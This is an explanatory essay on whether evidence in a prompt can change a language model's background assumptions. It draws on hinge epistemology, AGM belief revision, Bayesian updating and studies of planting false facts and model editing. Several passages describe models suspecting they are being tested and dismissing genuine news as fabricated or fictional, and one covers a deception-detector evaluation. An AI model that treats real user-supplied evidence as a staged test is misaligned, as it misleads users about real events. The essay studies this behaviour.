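# Can evidence alone change a language model's background assumptions?

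## What it means for a language model to hold and revise an assumption

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a model takes some things for granted when it handles new information, for example that its search tool returns real web pages or that arithmetic is reliable. A background assumption is an assumption that helps determine what counts as evidence for or against other claims. Philosophers also use the term "background commitments". Developers can change a model's assumptions by training it again, but it is harder to say whether evidence alone can change them while the model itself stays the same.

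A news report of an event after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data stop, can be evidence for different things depending on what the model assumes. OpenAI tells users in *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that its models' responses leave out such events unless a tool such as web search supplies them. Hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture and it answered "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web, so why don't they?*. Suppose a user pastes a newspaper's account of the raid into the conversation. If the model assumes that time has passed since its training and that users paste real articles, the account is strong evidence that the raid took place. If it assumes that the present is still the year in which its data stop, the account is evidence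 that a date is wrong somewhere. If it assumes that it is being tested, the account is evidence about the people who wrote the test. Google's Gemini has produced suspicious reasoning like this. It considered whether a clock was miscalibrated in *Gemini's hypothetical present*, and it took a nonfiction newsletter for fiction in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*.

If the model assumes the pages are real, a second article corroborates the first, but if it assumes it is being tested, the second article suggests that whoever built the test was thorough. The assumption determines what each new article is evidence for, so many more articles may leave it unchanged. Examining the article more closely doesn't help much either. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) asked models whether news passages from after their cutoffs were fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the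 invented passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones.

### Weights, context and training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the weights and the context. The weights are numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is the text available to the model in one conversation: the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any search results, and the model's own output so far. That output includes the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer.

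In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning is any further training after pretraining. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, the developer trains a second model to predict the ratings, and the developer then adjusts the first model's weights towards outputs that score well. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters can reward helpfulness, concision or elegance as well as truthfulness. The finished weights therefore reflect what people liked as well as what the text contained.

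### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

A language model may not hold any assumptions to revise. Hofweber and colleagues use a demanding definition, in which a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. A false belief is therefore defective in a way that a false daydream is not. The standard for a pretrained model's internal states is instead how well they match the training text, so a false picture of the world would be better by that standard if it predicted the text better. They argue that pretraining alone therefore yields no beliefs, though fine-tuning for truthfulness may.

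Most experimenters use a less demanding definition of belief. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) take what they call a deflationary approach, in which a model believes a claim if it presents the claim as true, can give grounds for it and reasons from it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, likewise use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. In this sense, a belief is a stable pattern of asserting a claim, reasoning from it and acting on it, whether or not the model has a mind.

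One can check whether there is such a pattern. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases that each turned on a yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a given player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For every case they collected 16 outputs, among them stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16, and that the log-odds of each yes-or-no decision *j* rose in a straight line with the log-odds of *z*:

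log-odds(decision *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log-odds(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0

A value of *z* can predict a model's answers only if those answers have something in common. For highly capable models, a *z* inferred from some of the answers ordered the remaining ones correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of this predictive performance, which gives some support to the many experiments that measure belief by asking for a number.

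Where researchers can see the token probabilities, they need not ask for a number at all. Hofweber and colleagues propose to put the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probability of every affirmative reply, *as*(*p*), and of every negative one, *ds*(*p*). The model's credence in *p*, meaning its strength of belief, is then

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

A model that gives 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and 0.2 to changing the subject has a credence of 0.75.

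All these measures take the model's output at face value, but the output may be role-play or an attempt to accommodate the user. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried to distinguish role-play from belief. They gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the new identity, though convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen sometimes worked. In more theatrical scenarios, such as one where the model was a secret agent guarding a bunker, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify as Gemini again. Gemini also dropped the Qwen identity more easily when it had been told to *pretend* to be Qwen than when it had been told it was Qwen, which is evidence against the idea that it was only following instructions. They conclude that the plain statement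 appeared to change what the model believed about itself. That seems the better interpretation, although role-play that could not be interrupted would produce the same transcripts.

Sokol and colleagues face the same difficulty with their own conversations. They could set aside answers that a model marked as hypothetical, but not answers in which it pretended without saying so. A partial check is whether the model presents the claim as its own. When Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B, it sometimes went along with them but almost always attributed them to the prompt.

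### Confidence, centrality and foundational role

Sokol and colleagues distinguish several properties that people may have in mind when they call a belief "deep" or "core." Confidence is how strongly the model holds the claim. Centrality is how much else would have to change if the claim turned out to be false. A model may be as confident that Madrid is the capital of Spain as it is of anything, including that the Moon landings happened, but the belief about the Moon landings is more central. A different Spanish capital would mean correcting maps and textbooks, whereas a faked Moon landing would discredit much of the historical and scientific record and the institutions that produced it. A claim is foundational when it helps determine what counts as evidence. Counting and measurement presuppose that 2 + 2 = 4, so anyone who puts two apples beside two others and counts five will conclude that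 they miscounted. Such claims resemble what Ludwig Wittgenstein called hinges, certainties that inquiry depends on and does not test.

A model can be confident of an assumption that lacks the other properties. It may be certain of the name of a minor character in a novel, though nothing else depends on it. An assumption can also have wide influence without the model being confident of it. In the news case, the suspicion of a test might govern how a model reads every article, even if the model, when asked, put the probability of a test at no more than 50%. That suspicion can also be checked without presupposing it. Background assumptions range from elementary arithmetic, which nobody could test without relying on it, to the honesty of one search tool, which a second tool could check.

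An experiment that lowers a model's stated probability for a claim has changed the model's confidence in that claim, but may not have changed a background assumption. To show that an assumption has changed, the experimenter has to show that later evidence now affects the model differently.

### The fixed-weights argument

A short argument seems to prove that no prompt could change a language model's background assumptions. A model with weights *W* computes a function *f_W* that takes each context *c* to a set of probabilities for what comes next. Adding a piece of evidence *e* changes the input from *c* to *c* + *e*, so the model's answer may well change. But *f_W* stays the same, and it already determined how the model would respond to *e*, and to every other text that fits into a context, before anyone found the evidence. Evidence in a prompt can therefore change the model's answer but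 not how the model responds to evidence. The new answer is also temporary, because the next conversation starts from a fresh context unless someone has stored the result, for example in notes that software loads into later conversations or in data for further training.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) addressed an older version of this puzzle. The rules of a learning machine should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history, so how can learning change them? Turing granted that the rules of operation never change. He replied that learning changes rules of a less pretentious kind, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while Congress passes and repeals statutes under it.

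A language model's constitution is *f_W*, the function its weights compute. Let *a* be a new article from the search tool, and let *e* be good evidence that the tool returns invented pages. If the model accepts the article in the context *c* + *a* but doubts it in the context *c* + *e* + *a*, then *e* has changed what the model counts as evidence, even though the same function produced both responses. Similarly, the laws that govern a person's brain don't change when that person stops trusting a newspaper.

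How far the fixed-weights argument holds depends partly on what counts as the believer. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from the instance, which is those weights together with a particular context. They had two models write several independent pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers was associated with which piece of reasoning the model had in its context. Instances of one model can thus hold different beliefs with the same weights, so the fixed-weights argument is sound as a claim about the model but does not apply to the instance.

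Turing's reply has limits. A person's change of mind lasts because experience alters the brain, but a model instance loses its revised assumption when the context ends. The reply also establishes only that a model with fixed weights *can* revise an assumption. Training may have made some assumptions impossible to revise, just as some constitutions forbid amending certain clauses. It may also have produced a model that gives up an assumption as readily when someone insists as when it is given evidence. Only experiments on a particular model can show whether either is true of it.

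### Context, internal intervention and training

Among the ways a model's assumptions might change, only the context presents evidence as text the model can reason about and doubt. Direct intervention on a model's internals presents no evidence, so if it leads a model to treat a scenario as real, it has acted more like a drug than an argument. Researchers can overwrite a fact stored in the weights without any training, or leave the weights alone and add a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it runs, a method called activation steering.

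Training changes *f_W*, and so changes how the model handles any later context. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about up to ten thousand false facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a marked part of the prompt. They then put facts from outside the training set in the same place. The training had changed how much weight the model gave to statements there. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on such a fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% in the fine-tuned one.

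Whether a training document is *evidence* for the model is disputed. Hofweber and colleagues hold that fine-tuning is an external modification and not the model's own response to reasons, although the model's beliefs should still cohere with one another afterwards. They also doubt that "evidence" has a clear sense for a system that does not perceive the world, but this doubt has less force now that models process live search results. The way training works supports their main point, because it adjusts the weights to make the document more probable without requiring the model to take into account who wrote it or why.

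However, a person who had read thousands of consistent reports of an event, and none to the contrary, would also believe it happened, and few would call that unreasonable. The model also learned most of what it knows from documents during pretraining, so if documents didn't count as evidence, it would have almost no evidence for anything. A better test is whether less credible documents change the model less. If an obvious hoax entrenches a claim as firmly as a careful report does, training is responding to something other than how well the evidence supports the claim.

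## What philosophers and logicians say about revising basic assumptions

In the last eighteen months of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote notes about things that people are certain of but have never checked. The notes, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*, respond to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who had listed truths he claimed to know for certain, among them that the Earth had existed for many years before his birth. Wittgenstein found the list interesting but thought "know" was the wrong word, because people come to know things by looking into them, and nobody has looked into whether the Earth existed a hundred years ago. Historians and geologists assume it did whenever they treat a document or a rock as evidence of something else.

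Section 341 compares such certainties to hinges, because people can question and doubt some things only if others are exempt from doubt. According to section 343, people would need these exemptions even if they had more time to check their assumptions: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Every check relies on something it doesn't test. Someone who tests one thermometer against another, for example, relies on the second thermometer and on their own eyes.

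In sections 96 to 99 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein suggests that hinges can change. He compares our beliefs to a river, in which some propositions harden and form a channel for the rest, which stay fluid. Over time, the hard ones may become fluid again. He distinguishes the movement of the water from a shift of the river bed, though he says there is no sharp division between them. The bank is partly rock, which hardly changes, and partly sand, which the water carries away. The same proposition may be tested at one time and used as a rule for testing others at another. *Wittgenstein on Scepticism and Certainty* treats these passages as part of a second line of thought that fits badly with the idea of fixed foundations and may undermine it.

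Coliva and Palmira's *Disagreement Unhinged, Constitutivism-Style* includes "Nobody has ever been on the Moon" among the propositions Wittgenstein regarded as hinges. Apollo 11 landed in the year his notes were published, and people gave up that belief because of broadcasts and newspaper reports. The reports could persuade them only because they still trusted broadcasts and newspapers. Evidence changed one basic assumption, but it counted as evidence because other assumptions stayed in place.

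Whether evidence can overturn a hinge depends on the kind of hinge. Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, points out that people normally trust "I have two hands" over evidence against it, so a person who couldn't see their hands would distrust their eyes. But after surgery on a badly damaged hand, the same person would look to find out whether they still had both. Wright uses the term Proper Hinges for propositions like "The Earth has existed for many years", which nothing could even appear to count against. Nothing supports it either, since fossils and records are evidence about the past only if there was one.

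A language model's trust in its search tool resembles the belief that one has hands. This trust may normally lead the model to accept a surprising article, but a notice that the tool is faulty would call the tool's reliability into question. The suspicion that a whole conversation is a staged test is closer to a Proper Hinge, because a sufficiently thorough test would contain the same articles and dates as a real conversation.

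### Whether reasons can reach a hinge

Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher who has written extensively on *On Certainty*, holds that hinges don't respond to reasons at all. He describes hinge certainty as a visceral conviction that shows in how people act. People don't arrive at it by reasoning, and discovering that it has no grounds doesn't weaken it. He thinks particular hinges express, in particular circumstances, a general certainty that one's picture of the world is not fundamentally wrong, so they can change as a person's ordinary beliefs change. Evidence can therefore change a hinge indirectly, by changing the beliefs around it, without anyone arguing the person out of it.

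Cases of radical deception challenge Pritchard's view. A woman who discovers that her home town is a film set, and her neighbours actors, seems to have excellent reasons to conclude that her picture of the world was fundamentally wrong. Pritchard's defenders could reply that she made the discovery by trusting her eyes and her memory, so part of the old picture survived. But they would then be conceding that reasons can overturn much of what she had never thought to question.

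Wright gives evidence a larger role. If he counts the books on a shelf and gets 26, his result presupposes that his eyes and memory are working and that books aren't appearing and disappearing unnoticed. He could check any of these, but each check would have its own presuppositions, and so on without end. He concludes that people may rationally trust a presupposition if there is no evidence against it and trying to justify it would start such a regress. He calls this permission an entitlement, and it lapses once there is specific evidence against the presupposition. Wright admits that Proper Hinges don't meet the second condition, because nobody knows how to begin justifying them. He hopes to extend the idea to them, but worries that the extended version might permit belief in God as readily as belief in the past.

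Wright also grants that an entitlement has no direct connection with how likely the presupposition is to be true. Coliva, in *Précis of Extended Rationality. A Hinge Epistemology*, objects that it is then hard to see how an entitlement could justify anything. Seeing a ball roll between two poles justifies the belief that someone has scored a goal only if a football match is going on, which a spectator can confirm from the ticket. Seeing a hand likewise justifies the belief that a hand is there only if there is a world of physical objects, but nothing comparable to the ticket can confirm that. She concludes that such general assumptions neither have nor need justification, because making them is part of being rational.

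Coliva and Palmira propose a way to tell these assumptions, or hinges, from beliefs that are merely hard to give up. Their test is whether evidence or argument could settle a disagreement about the proposition. "Nobody will ever land on the Sun" is only an entrenched belief because evidence could in principle settle it, whereas anything offered as evidence about whether there is an external world would presuppose one. A proposition is a hinge only if any evidence about it would either presuppose it or force people to abandon the practice that depends on it, so a present lack of evidence isn't enough.

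An assumption that evidence could overturn is not a genuine hinge, so by definition evidence alone cannot change genuine hinges. Trust in a single search tool fails this test, because a second tool could show that the first is unreliable. A more general trust in what people and tools report comes closer to passing. Coliva and Palmira treat the reliability of an informant as a hinge for the practice of learning from testimony, and a model that receives only text learns about current events entirely from such reports. It could check any one report against others, but it couldn't check them all at once. Whether evidence alone can change entrenched beliefs remains open, and these include most of the assumptions that matter in practice, such as whether a tool is reliable or what year it is.

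### Choosing a framework or revising a belief

Rudolf Carnap thought the limits of evidence come from language. His 1950 essay *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* defines a "framework" as a way of speaking about some kind of entity, together with rules for testing claims about it. Within the everyday language of physical things, people can use observation to answer whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk or whether King Arthur really lived. Carnap calls these internal questions. Whether the world of things as a whole is real is an external question, which observation can't answer because the rules for weighing observations belong to the framework.

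Carnap thought that philosophers who argued over the external question of whether things are real faced a practical choice between continuing to talk about things and talking only about sense impressions. Experience bears on the choice because it shows that the language of things works very efficiently. But Carnap insisted that this efficiency is a reason to use the language, not evidence that things are real. On his account, evidence can change beliefs within a framework and can show that a framework is clumsy, but someone still has to decide to replace it. For a language model, the developer usually makes that decision, and may train the model to treat search results as reports or as text to be doubted.

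Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, denied that there is a fundamental division between truths that rest on meaning and truths that rest on fact. Without that division, changing a framework is the same kind of thing as changing a belief. Quine argued that we test statements against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, we can infer that something in the system is false, but not which part. A person can keep any statement by changing enough of the others, for instance by calling a contrary observation a hallucination. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised, including the laws of logic. People almost never revise arithmetic because it is central to the system and they prefer to change as little as they can.

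Whether Quine's criticisms refute Carnap is still disputed. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that they leave Carnap's main points untouched. The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, because both require something besides evidence to change a basic assumption. Carnap thought that changing a framework takes a practical decision. Quine thought that evidence could lead us to revise any statement, but that it never determines which one. People choose by preferring simple theories and small changes to their existing beliefs, and a language model would choose by whatever preferences training has produced.

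Wright argues that necessity can't consist in centrality, or resistance to revision. A mathematician can tentatively propose a new axiom while being sure that, if it is true, it is necessarily true. Such resistance can still explain why a person or a model keeps trusting arithmetic when a count goes wrong.

### The logic of giving things up

In 1985 the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the choice that Quine described a precise form, now called AGM theory after their initials. An agent's beliefs form a belief set *K*, which contains every sentence the agent accepts and everything that follows logically from those sentences. There are no degrees of belief. Revising *K* by a new sentence *A* produces a new belief set, *K* ∗ *A*, which has to satisfy several postulates. The success postulate requires the new belief set to contain *A*. Another requires it to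 be consistent unless *A* contradicts itself. If *A* doesn't conflict with *K*, the agent adds *A* and its consequences and gives up nothing. If it does conflict, the agent first withdraws enough for "not *A*" to stop following, and then adds *A*:

*K* ∗ *A* = (*K* ÷ ¬*A*) + *A*

An agent can usually withdraw a belief in several ways. Gärdenfors and Makinson later introduced an entrenchment ordering, which ranks an agent's beliefs by how reluctant the agent would be to give them up. If one belief follows from another, it must be at least as entrenched, because nobody can drop a conclusion and keep the premise that implies it. Only logical truths have the top rank, so under AGM theory evidence could overturn any belief except those. Quine thought evidence could overturn logical truths too.

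Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that their search tool returns only true reports and that there has been no raid. The tool then returns an article reporting a raid. Under the success postulate, both must accept that the article appeared, so they can no longer hold both of their earlier beliefs. Ana's trust in the tool is more entrenched than her belief that there was no raid, so she concludes that there was one. Ben's belief that there was no raid is more entrenched than his trust in the tool, so he concludes that the tool is unreliable. They reach different conclusions from the same beliefs and evidence without breaking any rule of logic.

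An entrenchment ordering amounts to a ranking of possible situations by plausibility. For the situations in which the article appears, Ana's and Ben's rankings might look like this, with 1 as the most plausible:

| Situation | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is honest and there was a raid | 1 | 2 |
| The tool is unreliable and there was no raid | 2 | 1 |
| The tool is unreliable but there was a raid | 3 | 3 |

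AGM theory takes the ordering as an input and returns only a set of beliefs. It therefore doesn't determine how Ben should rank things after the article, or how he should respond to what he learns next. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed rules for changing the ordering itself. When an agent learns *A*, any two situations in which *A* is true keep their relative order, and so do any two in which *A* is false. Learning *A* never lowers a situation in which *A* is true relative to one in which it is false. The rules don't specify how far it rises, so two agents can follow all of them and still end up with different orderings.

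Suppose Ben now learns from a colleague who was there that the raid took place. He has to drop his favourite situation, and the best one left is that the tool is honest and there was a raid, so he trusts the tool again. The rules guarantee this result if he gave each matching situation without an article the same rank. Evidence from a source that doesn't depend on the tool has restored a background assumption.

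Suppose instead that Ben had found it more plausible that the tool was unreliable and happened to be right than that it was honest. Both possibilities include the article and the raid, so neither discovery would have changed which one he found more plausible, and he would have continued to distrust the tool. Only evidence that differs between the two, such as an audit of the tool's other articles, could have changed his mind. More generally, if two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything an agent will ever observe, the rules never change which one the agent finds more plausible. This is true of the hypotheses that a test is perfectly staged and that everything is real, so Wright's notion of a Proper Hinge has an exact counterpart here.

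The Darwiche–Pearl rules have awkward consequences too. Suppose a single message tells an agent that both the search tool and the calculator work, and the agent later learns that the search tool is broken. "Both work" is false in every situation with a broken search tool, so the rules don't let the message change how plausible the agent finds those situations relative to each other. The agent therefore loses the message's assurance about the calculator for no good reason. Logicians have suggested many standards for deciding what to give up, but *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) notes that no single theory has won acceptance.

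AGM theory starts once the agent has settled what it has learned, but background assumptions have much of their influence before then. Ben took in the sentence "the tool returned an article", so he could still doubt the article. If he had taken in "there was a raid", the success postulate would have required him to believe it. Some logicians drop the postulate and let agents reject new information, but the agent then needs a further standard for what to reject, which is another input in addition to the new information.

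### Parameters, architecture and hinges

Neural networks might seem to offer a physical version of the difference between hinges and other beliefs. Suppose an engineer wants a network to judge from photographs whether two children are siblings. It represents the photographs as lists of *n* numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂, and computes a score:

score = *v*₁ᵀ*Av*₂ + *b*

Here *A* is an *n* × *n* grid of numbers that the network learns, and *b* is one more learned number. Because siblinghood is mutual, training should make *A* roughly symmetric, so that swapping the photographs barely changes the score. The engineer can instead have the network learn only a triangular half, *U*, and use *U* + *U*ᵀ in place of *A*. That sum is symmetric whatever numbers *U* contains. Both networks treat siblinghood as mutual, but only the one with the full grid could have learned otherwise from different data. On this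 proposal, a network's ordinary beliefs lie in its parameters, which training adjusts, and its hinges lie in its architecture, which training does not change.

A program that reasons in symbolic logic can show the same contrast. It might store "if *x* is a sibling of *y*, then *y* is a sibling of *x*" as a fact, which a user could delete, or it might use a rule of inference to get from the first claim to the second. Both versions give the same answers, so the proposal is right that we can't tell from a system's behaviour at one moment how its beliefs could change.

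The proposal is hard to apply to real examples. Its advocates count "I am currently on Earth" as a hinge and "101 is a prime number" as an ordinary belief. But a human brain seems to store both in much the same way, and so does a language model. The claim about 101 also looks more fundamental, since its truth doesn't depend on where anyone is. One reply is that the brain's structure, as well as the person's learning, encodes being on Earth, though it is hard to see how it could. Building an assumption in also doesn't guarantee that it will govern what a capable system concludes. Physicists learned to reason with relativity and quantum mechanics despite strong contrary intuitions, and a network might similarly learn to compensate for a built-in assumption.

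A language model's architecture is much too narrow a counterpart to the basic assumptions philosophers discuss. The transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens and bases each prediction only on earlier tokens. It doesn't determine what a model assumes about arithmetic, dates or search tools. The same architecture, trained on different text, could produce a model that consistently answers that 2 + 2 = 5 or treats every search result as fiction. If only architecture counted as basic, nearly all the assumptions that affect how a model interprets evidence would be ordinary beliefs.

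A model's weights are too broad a counterpart to hinges, because they also store beliefs that evidence can easily change. For example, the weights may store the name of a company's chief executive, but the model may readily accept from a news article that someone else now has the job. If no text in the context changes how a model uses later evidence about some matter, the assumption behind that response works as a hinge while the weights stay fixed, even if further training could easily remove it.

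Wittgenstein's comparison of basic assumptions to a riverbed fits a language model better than his comparison of them to the hinges of a door. Within a conversation, the context corresponds to the moving water and the weights to the bed, which training can shift. The comparison fails in one respect, since water gradually reshapes its bed but a conversation leaves the weights unchanged.

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being arational from being irrational, which helps to identify when such rigidity is a fault. A toaster is arational because no norms of rationality apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms apply and the person violates them. A symmetry that an engineer has built into a network is like the toaster, so ignoring evidence is not a fault in it. A trained model that weighs sources sensibly on most subjects but disregards every source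 on one subject is more like the irrational person, if norms of rationality apply to it at all.

### Changing a model's beliefs by hand

In model editing, researchers try to change what a model treats as true by altering its weights, often with a few steps of fine-tuning. They might change the model's answer about Beyoncé's latest album from *Renaissance* to *Cowboy Carter*, then check whether related answers change, such as the number of albums she has released, and whether unrelated ones, such as her birthplace, stay the same. Hase and colleagues describe twelve open problems with model editing, and the first is the problem of background beliefs.

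A puzzle about ravens illustrates how the support that evidence gives a claim can depend on background beliefs. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple seems to support the first claim. How much support the apple gives depends on how many objects the observer believes are still unobserved. If every raven so far has been black and the only object left turns out to be a green apple, the observer can be certain that all ravens are black.

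Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that all ravens are black and a 50% chance that exactly one of *N* unobserved objects is a green raven. If the observer picks one of these objects at random and it is not a green raven, the probability that all ravens are black rises from 50% to *N* / (2*N* − 1). That is 100% if *N* is 1, about 67% if *N* is 2, and about 50.3% if *N* is 100. Two observers who disagree about *N* can therefore look at the same object, reason perfectly, and reach very different conclusions.

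A model that draws a strange conclusion from a new fact may therefore be reasoning badly, or it may be reasoning well from an unusual background belief. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had checked which was true, and they recommend measuring a model's relevant background beliefs before judging its response. The number of objects in the world is not a hinge, because an observer could find out more about it. The example shows that the weight of evidence depends on a background belief, but it doesn't show that evidence can't change that belief.

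Editing also resembles AGM revision with only the success postulate. The editor makes the model accept a sentence, but nothing specifies which other beliefs the model should give up. If an editor convinced a model that the Moon is made of cheese, should it conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock? Nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can mark the model's answer wrong. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would also want to know who said so and what they meant, but an editing method typically supplies only the sentence to complete and its new ending, without a source.

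Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few steps of fine-tuning would trigger any revision process the model already has. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and training on human ratings uses a fixed set of judgements, so neither requires the model to take in new information and adjust its other beliefs. As contrary evidence, they mention that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative than from noisy ones.

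To measure how far editing falls short, the researchers built a simplified world from facts in Wikidata, a public database. In that world some properties made others likely. For example, a person who had studied at a school of architecture would probably be an architect. The researchers trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world and calculated the exact probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after learning each new fact. After the edits, the model's probabilities for related claims consistently differed from the ideal ones, even in a world where they had written all the dependencies themselves.

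## What probability theory allows evidence to change

Probability theory can express the difference between one report of a raid and fifty, which AGM theory can't because it has no degrees of belief. It gives every claim a probability between 0 and 1, and Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change that probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a reasoner who learns *E* sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with *E* to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. The probabilities of any two possibilities that fit the evidence therefore stay in the same ratio.

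For a claim *C*, the rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

P(*C* | *E*) / P(not *C* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)] × [P(*C*) / P(not *C*)]

P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds on the claim before the evidence. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

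The reasoner has to supply both the prior odds and the likelihoods. Everyone can agree on some likelihoods. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.6. But there is no known frequency that settles how likely a search tool is to report a raid that never happened. Trusting the tool means giving such a false report a low probability, so this is one place where a background assumption enters the calculation.

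Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.001, which is odds of 1 to 999. Each report of it has probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If the reports are independent, their ratios multiply. Five reports multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, giving odds of 1,024 to 999 and a probability of about 0.51. Ten reports raise the probability to 0.999. But if five newspapers all copied the same agency story, they would count as one report, and the probability would rise only to 0.004.

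### Probabilities of 0 and 1

Evidence cannot change a prior of 0, because the prior odds are then 0, and 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0. Nor can it change a prior of 1, which gives the alternative a probability of 0. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes asks how probable it is that a Mr Smith has perfect extrasensory perception. He rejects zero as too dogmatic, since no amount of evidence could then change the reasoner's mind.

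Enough evidence can overcome a very small prior probability. With reports like those above, a claim with a prior of one in a million reaches even odds after ten reports, and one with a prior of one in a billion reaches them after fifteen. A belief that has survived a few pieces of contrary evidence may therefore still change with more.

Some philosophers conclude that a rational person should give every logically consistent claim a probability above 0. This requirement, known as regularity, is harder to defend when there are infinitely many possibilities. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives probability 0 to the coin being exactly fair, and this seems coherent.

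Learning can also create certainties. Bayes' rule in its standard form treats evidence as certain, so a reasoner who takes in "there was a raid" can never again doubt it, even if the newspaper prints a retraction. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more flexible rule, under which an experience might raise the probability of *E* to 0.9 instead of 1:

new P(*C*) = 0.9 × P(*C* | *E*) + 0.1 × P(*C* | not *E*)

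The rule doesn't determine where the 0.9 comes from, so it needs yet another input.

The last step of a standard language model's computation gives every token a probability above 0. Such a model is never completely certain of anything, by the measure of credence that Hofweber and colleagues propose. Literal certainty therefore wouldn't stop it from responding to evidence as Bayes' rule requires, though it may still fail to do so for other reasons.

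### A setting that may be staged

An assumption held with much less than certainty can have nearly the same effect. Take the claim with a prior of 0.001 again, but suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 0.5 chance that someone has staged the setting. The claim has the same prior whether or not the setting is staged. In a staged setting, each report appears with probability 0.8 whether or not the claim is true. In a real one, each report appears with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, as before.

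Write *s* for the prior probability of staging. If the claim is true, *n* reports have probability 0.8ⁿ in either setting. If it is false, they have probability *s* × 0.8ⁿ + (1 − *s*) × 0.2ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for all *n* reports together:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1/4)ⁿ]

As reports accumulate, (1/4)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/*s*, which it can never exceed. With *s* = 0.5, any number of reports can at most double the odds on the claim, from 1:999 to 2:999, a probability of about 0.002. With *s* = 0.01, the ratio is capped at 100, and the claim's probability can't rise above about 0.09.

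| Reports | Claim, if staging is impossible | Claim, *s* = 0.5 | Staging, *s* = 0.5 | Claim, *s* = 0.01 | Staging, *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0016 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.0020 | 0.998 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The reports do persuade the reasoner that the setting is staged. Each report has a probability of 0.8 whether the setting is staged or the claim is true, so the reports can't change the ratio between their probabilities. If staging starts out 500 times as probable as the claim, it stays 500 times as probable. Both become more probable as the remaining possibility, that the setting is real and the claim false, becomes less probable. Staging gets nearly all of the increase because it started out more probable. The reports could bring the claim to even odds only if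 the reasoner began by thinking staging about as improbable as the claim.

Jaynes found the same effect in telepathy experiments with a Mrs Stewart, whose scores were very unlikely to occur by chance. If a reader starts out thinking deception is more likely than telepathy, more sensational results are stronger evidence of deception.

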